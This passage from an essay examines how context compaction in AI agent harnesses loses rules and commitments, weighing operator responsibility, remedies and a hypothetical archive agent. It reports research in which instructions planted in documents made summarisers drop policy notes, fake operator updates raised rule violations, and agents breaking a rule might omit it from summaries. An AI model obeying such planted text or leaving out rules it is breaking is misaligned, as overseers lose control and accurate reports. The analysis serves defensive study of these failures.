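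The harness can also make a model that usually follows rules seem unreliable. GLM-5.1 broke no rules after ordinary compaction in Chen's main experiment, but it broke them in 14 of 20 episodes when Chen used the summariser from LangMem, a widely available memory library. The two tests may have used different mixes of tasks, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole difference.

The operator can override most of these defaults or, according to Anthropic, use their own summariser. Amazon's *Compaction*, part of the documentation for its Bedrock cloud service, describes a setting, off by default, that pauses Claude after each summary, which would let somebody check it before work resumes. Operators can't read OpenAI's encrypted summaries, so anyone who wants to check what a summary says has to choose a different design from the start.

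Operators may also choose a cheaper summariser. Salle and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, write summaries for larger ones. GPT-5.4's score on reproducing research papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43 and GPT-5.3-Codex's from 0.38 to 0.18, while Claude Opus 4.6 did about as well as before. An operator therefore can't assume that a cheaper summariser is harmless with one model because it was harmless with another. The scores measure task performance, so they don't show how many commitments the smaller model's summaries lost.

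The summariser is the most direct cause of an omission. It can also be to blame if models are moral agents, but that is as unsettled as whether they have autonomy. In practice, a model can't compensate the family or change its own training, so the people who chose it have to answer for what it does.

### Choosing a policy without choosing each omission

It may be that none of these people wanted the agent to forget the family. Salle and colleagues prompted the summariser to include "Key user requests, constraints, or preferences that should persist". Anyone who used that prompt in good faith was trying to keep the rules, but the models still left out most of them as the summaries accumulated.

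Chen and colleagues explain that compaction can fail despite good intentions because it requires predicting what the agent will need before anyone knows what it will do next. About 90% of the failures in their tests were omissions, and the rest involved invented or altered information.

A worked example in Navid's *Automatic context compaction* (2025) shows an ordinary loss of this kind. An agent handles five customer-service tickets while the harness compacts its context twice. The agent drafts a reply assuring a customer who received the wrong item that the logistics team will arrange the correct one. The first summary includes this assurance, but the second records only that the ticket has gone to the logistics team and is complete. Navid wanted the agent to keep outcomes and discard the text of its replies, so the summariser worked as intended. Nobody chose to drop that particular assurance,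 and its loss probably did no harm because the draft was still in the ticketing system.

An operator whose agents use compaction is like a company that shreds its files every thirty days. The company chooses a rule that will destroy contracts, without choosing which ones. If an operator's agents adopt 100 limits on what to touch, and a summary has a 36.8% chance of losing each one, the operator should expect to lose about 37 but can't predict which. Researchers have now published such rates, so an operator can foresee losses like these even if it doesn't intend any particular one.

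But some omissions are deliberate. An operator who learns of the archive agent's resolution and then tells the summariser to leave out "old restrictions" has chosen to remove it, just as if they had deleted the sentence by hand. Logs showing when someone changed the prompt or threshold, and what they knew at the time, would help distinguish deliberate omissions from careless ones.

Outsiders can also cause omissions. Chen planted instructions in documents the agent would read, directing the summariser to drop policy notes to stay within its budget. With these instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke company rules in 65% of episodes, though it had completely resisted a simpler planted instruction. Somebody who wanted the family's letters online could add a similar instruction to an email to the archive. That person would be chiefly to blame, but the harness developer would still have let the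 summariser follow instructions from untrusted text.

### What it would have cost to keep the commitment

The operator's responsibility depends partly on what they could have done instead. The studies tested several changes, and the effects were large.

| Change | Constraints kept before | Constraints kept after |
|---|---|---|
| Chen: raise the summary's limit from 15 words to 300 | 23% | 88% |
| Wang and colleagues: add a request to preserve constraints (two models) | 1.3% and 3.3% | 24.8% and 37.6% |
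| Wang and colleagues: store constraints in a separate list | 1.1% | 90.3% |

The figures from Wang and colleagues come from long, varied chats, the hardest of their three settings, so they aren't comparable with Chen's. In the other two settings, the separate list kept 93.7% and 95.1% of the constraints. A small model built the list by reading each user message and adding any lasting constraint. The harness then attached the list to the summary, which the ordinary summariser wrote as usual. Reading 100,000 tokens of chat this way took at most about 13 seconds.

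To fix this, Chen stored the rules outside the conversation and restored them word for word after every compaction. This added about 47 tokens and reduced violations to 0% on all seven models. It didn't make the agents overcautious either. Three of the models were also given permitted tasks that resembled the forbidden ones, and they completed 99% of them, compared with 90% when the rule was just somewhere in the conversation.

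Suppose that input costs $5 per million tokens and the archive agent makes 1,000 requests after its first compaction. Including a 47-token note in every request would add

$$1000\times47\times\frac{5}{1{,}000{,}000}\approx0.24$$

dollars to the bill. Reviving the earlier agent twenty times, at the $6 a run assumed earlier, would cost $120.

Whether an instruction survives compaction sometimes depends only on where someone put it. Chen found that compaction increased violations by 50 percentage points when the rule was in a user's message, but not at all when it was in the system message, which the harness preserved. According to Anthropic, Claude Code similarly reloads most of its startup content after compaction but replaces the conversation with a summary. An instruction may therefore survive in a startup file when it would have been lost from the chat.

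*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that agents lose constraints because the summariser rewrites the text, not because the text gets shorter. It cites a study in which agents solved as many coding problems when placeholders replaced old tool results as when a model summarised the history. But Salle and colleagues point out that both methods in that study kept the original instructions in context, so neither could have lost them. Shortening the text without rewriting it can also remove constraints. When Wang and colleagues kept only the five most recent messages, almost none of the constraints from the start of the conversation survived.

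It matters, then, whether the shortened context still includes the words that state the commitment. Placeholders would have worked fairly well for the archive agent because they replace the letters but keep the agent's own statements. The resolution would have stayed in the context, though without the letters that justified it. Eventually, the agent's own statements would also have filled the window.

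### Commitments that these methods miss

The list that Wang and colleagues built would not have included the archive agent's resolution, even if their method had worked perfectly. The small model extracts constraints only from the user's messages and discards any that don't clearly apply to later work. It uses the agent's previous message only to work out what the user is referring to. No user had mentioned withholding the family's letters.

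A harness developer could have the extractor read the agent's output as well, but agents constantly write things like "I'll leave this file for now". The extractor would have to distinguish lasting resolutions from passing remarks, and nobody appears to have measured how well it could. Chen's method has a related limit, because it requires a rule that somebody can quote. If the archive agent had skipped the family's letters each time without writing down why, there would have been nothing to quote. On Dworkin's account, such a pattern would support only substituted judgment anyway.

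Reasons are harder to preserve than rules. The awkward remark and the thirty letters it affects take up about 24,800 tokens, or 2.5% of the archive agent's window. The harness could keep one such set in context permanently, but twenty sets would fill 496,000 tokens, nearly half the window. Preserving a reason based on small hints in hundreds of letters could require keeping most of the collection in context.

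Chen and colleagues' remedy catches some losses that a list would miss. Their system lets the agent continue with its full context while another model writes the summary, then checks the summary against what the agent did in the meantime. It improved accuracy by up to 8.8 percentage points and saved time. But the agent took an average of only two to four steps while the other model wrote the summary, and the check can protect only what mattered in those steps. The archive agent won't try to publish the letters until weeks after it made its resolution, so the check would probably miss the loss of that resolution too.

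If compaction preserved every stated rule but lost a reason scattered across the transcript, the operator has done most of what current methods allow. However, the operator could also have saved the transcript. At about four characters per token, 900,000 tokens of text take up about 3.6 megabytes, less than many photographs.

### Relying on a loss that someone could have prevented

An operator who could have preserved the record of a commitment for a few cents has less right to rely on its absence. Similarly, a company that routinely shreds its meeting minutes can't use their absence as proof that a meeting decided nothing. When someone deliberately destroys a document, courts sometimes go further and infer that it would have counted against that person.

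A weaker claim gives the archive's owner extra duties before publication. The owner should search the old summaries and transcript, pay for restoring the text, and keep the letters offline until that is done. If the owner's settings removed the agent's objection, telling the family that the agent no longer objects is not enough.

These duties don't make the resolution correct or give the earlier agent the final decision. Enforcing them also shouldn't punish somebody other than the person who neglected them. If the whole family has read the remark and wants the letters online, refusing to publish them because the owner was careless would harm the people the resolution was meant to protect.

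The owner's share of the blame also depends on what others told them. xAI tells developers who use its compaction service that they can "safely drop the original messages" afterwards. That may be true for continuing a conversation, but a developer who followed the advice could delete the only copy of a commitment. xAI would then share responsibility for making it unrecoverable. The owner would still be the one proposing to benefit from the loss, and should still ask the family before publishing.

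People who would gain from the later agent's compliance should not choose by themselves which earlier state to revive. Suppose the owner wants to publish before an anniversary. If the owner revives the agent from after its second compaction, it will have its conclusion but no letters to support it, and might readily abandon that conclusion. The owner could also influence the answer through the wording of the briefing. Neither tactic requires a lie, and an owner eager to publish might use either without noticing.

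English law handles a similar conflict by cancelling any gift a will makes to someone who witnessed the will, even if the witness acted honestly. The archive could likewise let the owner supply facts but have someone else, perhaps an archivist from another department or a person named by the family, choose the state and approve the briefing. The same restriction should apply to anyone who would gain if the letters stayed private. Before any dispute begins, an operator who works alone can at least write down the rule for choosing a state.

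This is harder to arrange when the interested party is the laboratory. Suppose an agent resolved not to help with one of the laboratory's own projects. The laboratory would control the weights, the saved states and the questions, and outsiders could check the consultation only if the laboratory gave them access.

### When the earlier agent writes the summary

In many harnesses, the working model also writes the summary. This is the default in the testing software from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The earlier agent therefore selects what information the later one receives, rather as if Margo had written the notes her carers would use to tell her about her past.

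If the agent leaves its own resolution out of the first summary, the owner might argue that the agent has revoked it. The later agent can't revoke the resolution by forgetting it, but the agent writing the first summary still has the resolution and every letter in context, so it seems to meet Dworkin's condition that a change of mind must come while the person is still in charge.

An agent can leave something out of a summary without having changed its mind. Under English law, tearing up a will revokes it only if the person intends to revoke it, so someone who accidentally throws theirs out with the newspapers hasn't revoked it. In Chen's experiment, most rules survived a limit of 300 words but most disappeared under a limit of 15. If every omission were a revocation, the agent's convictions would depend on a word limit that somebody else had set.

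The summariser is also doing a different job. In their prompt, Salle and colleagues tell the model to summarise conversations and don't mention reconsidering earlier decisions. Using the same model for both jobs doesn't ensure that the summary keeps what matters. Wang and colleagues added constraints to research sessions that gpt-oss-120b had produced, then had the same model summarise the sessions. It kept 8.4% of the constraints. The model had never worked under them, though, so it might do better with its own resolutions.

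The archive can test whether an omission was deliberate by returning to the state just before the summary and generating ten more summaries. If six of them mention the family, the original probably left it out by chance. If none do, the archive can ask the agent in that state whether it still intends to withhold the letters. If the agent clearly says it no longer does and gives a reason, that would be good evidence of a real change of mind.

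In the archive example, the fourth summary was the first to omit the exclusion. The agent that wrote it had already lost the letters and the reasoning, so even if it had omitted the exclusion deliberately, it would have been in no position to reconsider the resolution.

If the archive's owner set the restriction, the agent could not lift it by leaving it out of a summary. Salle and colleagues add that an agent already breaking a rule may have little incentive to include that rule in a summary. An operator who finds that an order has disappeared should therefore check what the agent was doing just before the order was lost.

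Much of this trouble is avoidable if somebody asks the agent before compaction what must be kept. UK AISI's software can already warn a model to save material to a memory tool when compaction is near. A more specific question would be, "What have you decided not to do, and why?" The answer would resemble a real advance directive more closely than a sentence from an old transcript does, because the agent would give it knowing that it was about to lose its memory. Asking also takes far fewer resources than reviving the agent later, and it avoids creating a second agent that might disagree with the first.

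### Human memory loss that people cause or accept

The contrast between misfortune and choice is imperfect, because governments and patients have some control over how many people get dementia. The Lancet Commission on dementia estimated in 2024 that dealing with 14 risk factors, including hearing loss, high blood pressure and smoking, could prevent or delay about 45% of cases.

But nobody has that kind of control over a particular memory. A smoker can't choose to forget one promise and keep another, and the Commission's estimate describes a population, so it can't show that Margo would have stayed well if she had lived differently. When someone does have close control over a patient's mind, people already judge the case as they would judge the archive case. If a carer sedated Margo and then cited her lack of protest as consent, few would accept the argument.

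Doctors also cause memory loss, on purpose or as a known risk. Electroconvulsive therapy, a treatment for severe depression, can erase memories of the preceding weeks or months, and patients normally agree to it knowing this. Comparing compaction to this treatment is a weak defense for an operator, because patients agree to the treatment for their own benefit and don't thereby agree to let other people exploit the gap. A hospital that had promised to waive a patient's bill couldn't demand payment just because the treatment had erased the patient's memory of the promise. Operators also rarely ask agents for consent, and an agent couldn't consent on the family's behalf anyway.

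A more practical defence of the operator is that long work would be impossible without forgetting. The archive agent has used more than 4,000,000 tokens in a window that holds 1,000,000. Even Navid's five short tickets took 17 requests and a total of 109,269 input tokens without compaction, because the agent reread the growing history with every request. The archive had to shorten the agent's context, but that doesn't mean it had to lose one sentence about the family, which would have taken up a tiny part of the window.

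Keeping old transcripts has drawbacks besides the cost of storage. The archive agent's transcript includes private letters from every donor, and someone could steal it. Contracts with donors may also require the archive to delete copies by a certain date. If there are good reasons not to keep the whole history, a short record of the agent's commitments becomes more important.

The cause of a loss can determine who has to investigate, who pays, and who should stay out of choosing which agent to consult, but not whose verdict should count. Margo's directive would have the same authority whether her dementia came from bad luck or from years of boxing. Likewise, if the later agent is right about the letters, it is still right even if the owner's carelessness caused the loss.

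### The record to make before compaction

The agent should record each commitment as soon as it makes it, because its context is fullest just before compaction and it may overlook something then. The harness should store the record outside the conversation and restore it after every compaction. The record for the family's letters could look like this:

| Entry | What the archive agent would write |
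|---|---|
| Commitment | Do not publish the family's letters, listed in the attached index |
| Made by | The agent, on its own initiative; the owner gave no such order |
| Reasons | A remark in letter 212 changes how thirty others read, and the family may not know about it |
| Scope | Covers online publication; does not cover cataloguing, or showing the letters to the family |
| Ends if | The family reads the remark and agrees to publication, or the owner decides after reading this record |
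| Who may revive this state | The head archivist and a person named by the family, acting together |

The reasons refer to letters by number, so the later agent can open those letters without the harness keeping all 24,800 tokens in context. If a reason depends on the whole collection, the record should include that fact and identify the saved state in which the agent had read all the letters.

The "Made by" entry stops a later agent from mistaking the resolution for an order. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a failure called authority collapse, in which a memory system keeps a claim but drops the limits on its use, so the claim seems to have more authority than its source had. The failure occurred in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. Labelling each stored memory with its authority eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

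Somebody also has to update the record. The same paper reports that when facts changed over time, memory systems that only added entries did worse than systems with no memory, while those that revoked contradicted entries stayed accurate. If the family consents, the archive should show that the commitment ended, who ended it, and why. Deleting the entry would leave a later agent unable to tell whether anyone had considered the matter.

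Keeping a written record of a rule doesn't ensure that an agent follows it. Chen placed a fake policy update from the operator in the agent's recent messages, and violations rose from 0% to 17% even though the real rule was still in context. Labeling the rule as one that nothing in the conversation could override reduced violations only to 10%. The archive should therefore lock the publishing tool for the family's letters and have a person unlock it, so that a convincing message to the agent isn't enough to get them published.

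The final entry should include names, because once a dispute starts the owner may be the only person with access to the saved state. It should also set a date for deleting that state, which contains every donor's letters, and require the archive to notify the family before then.
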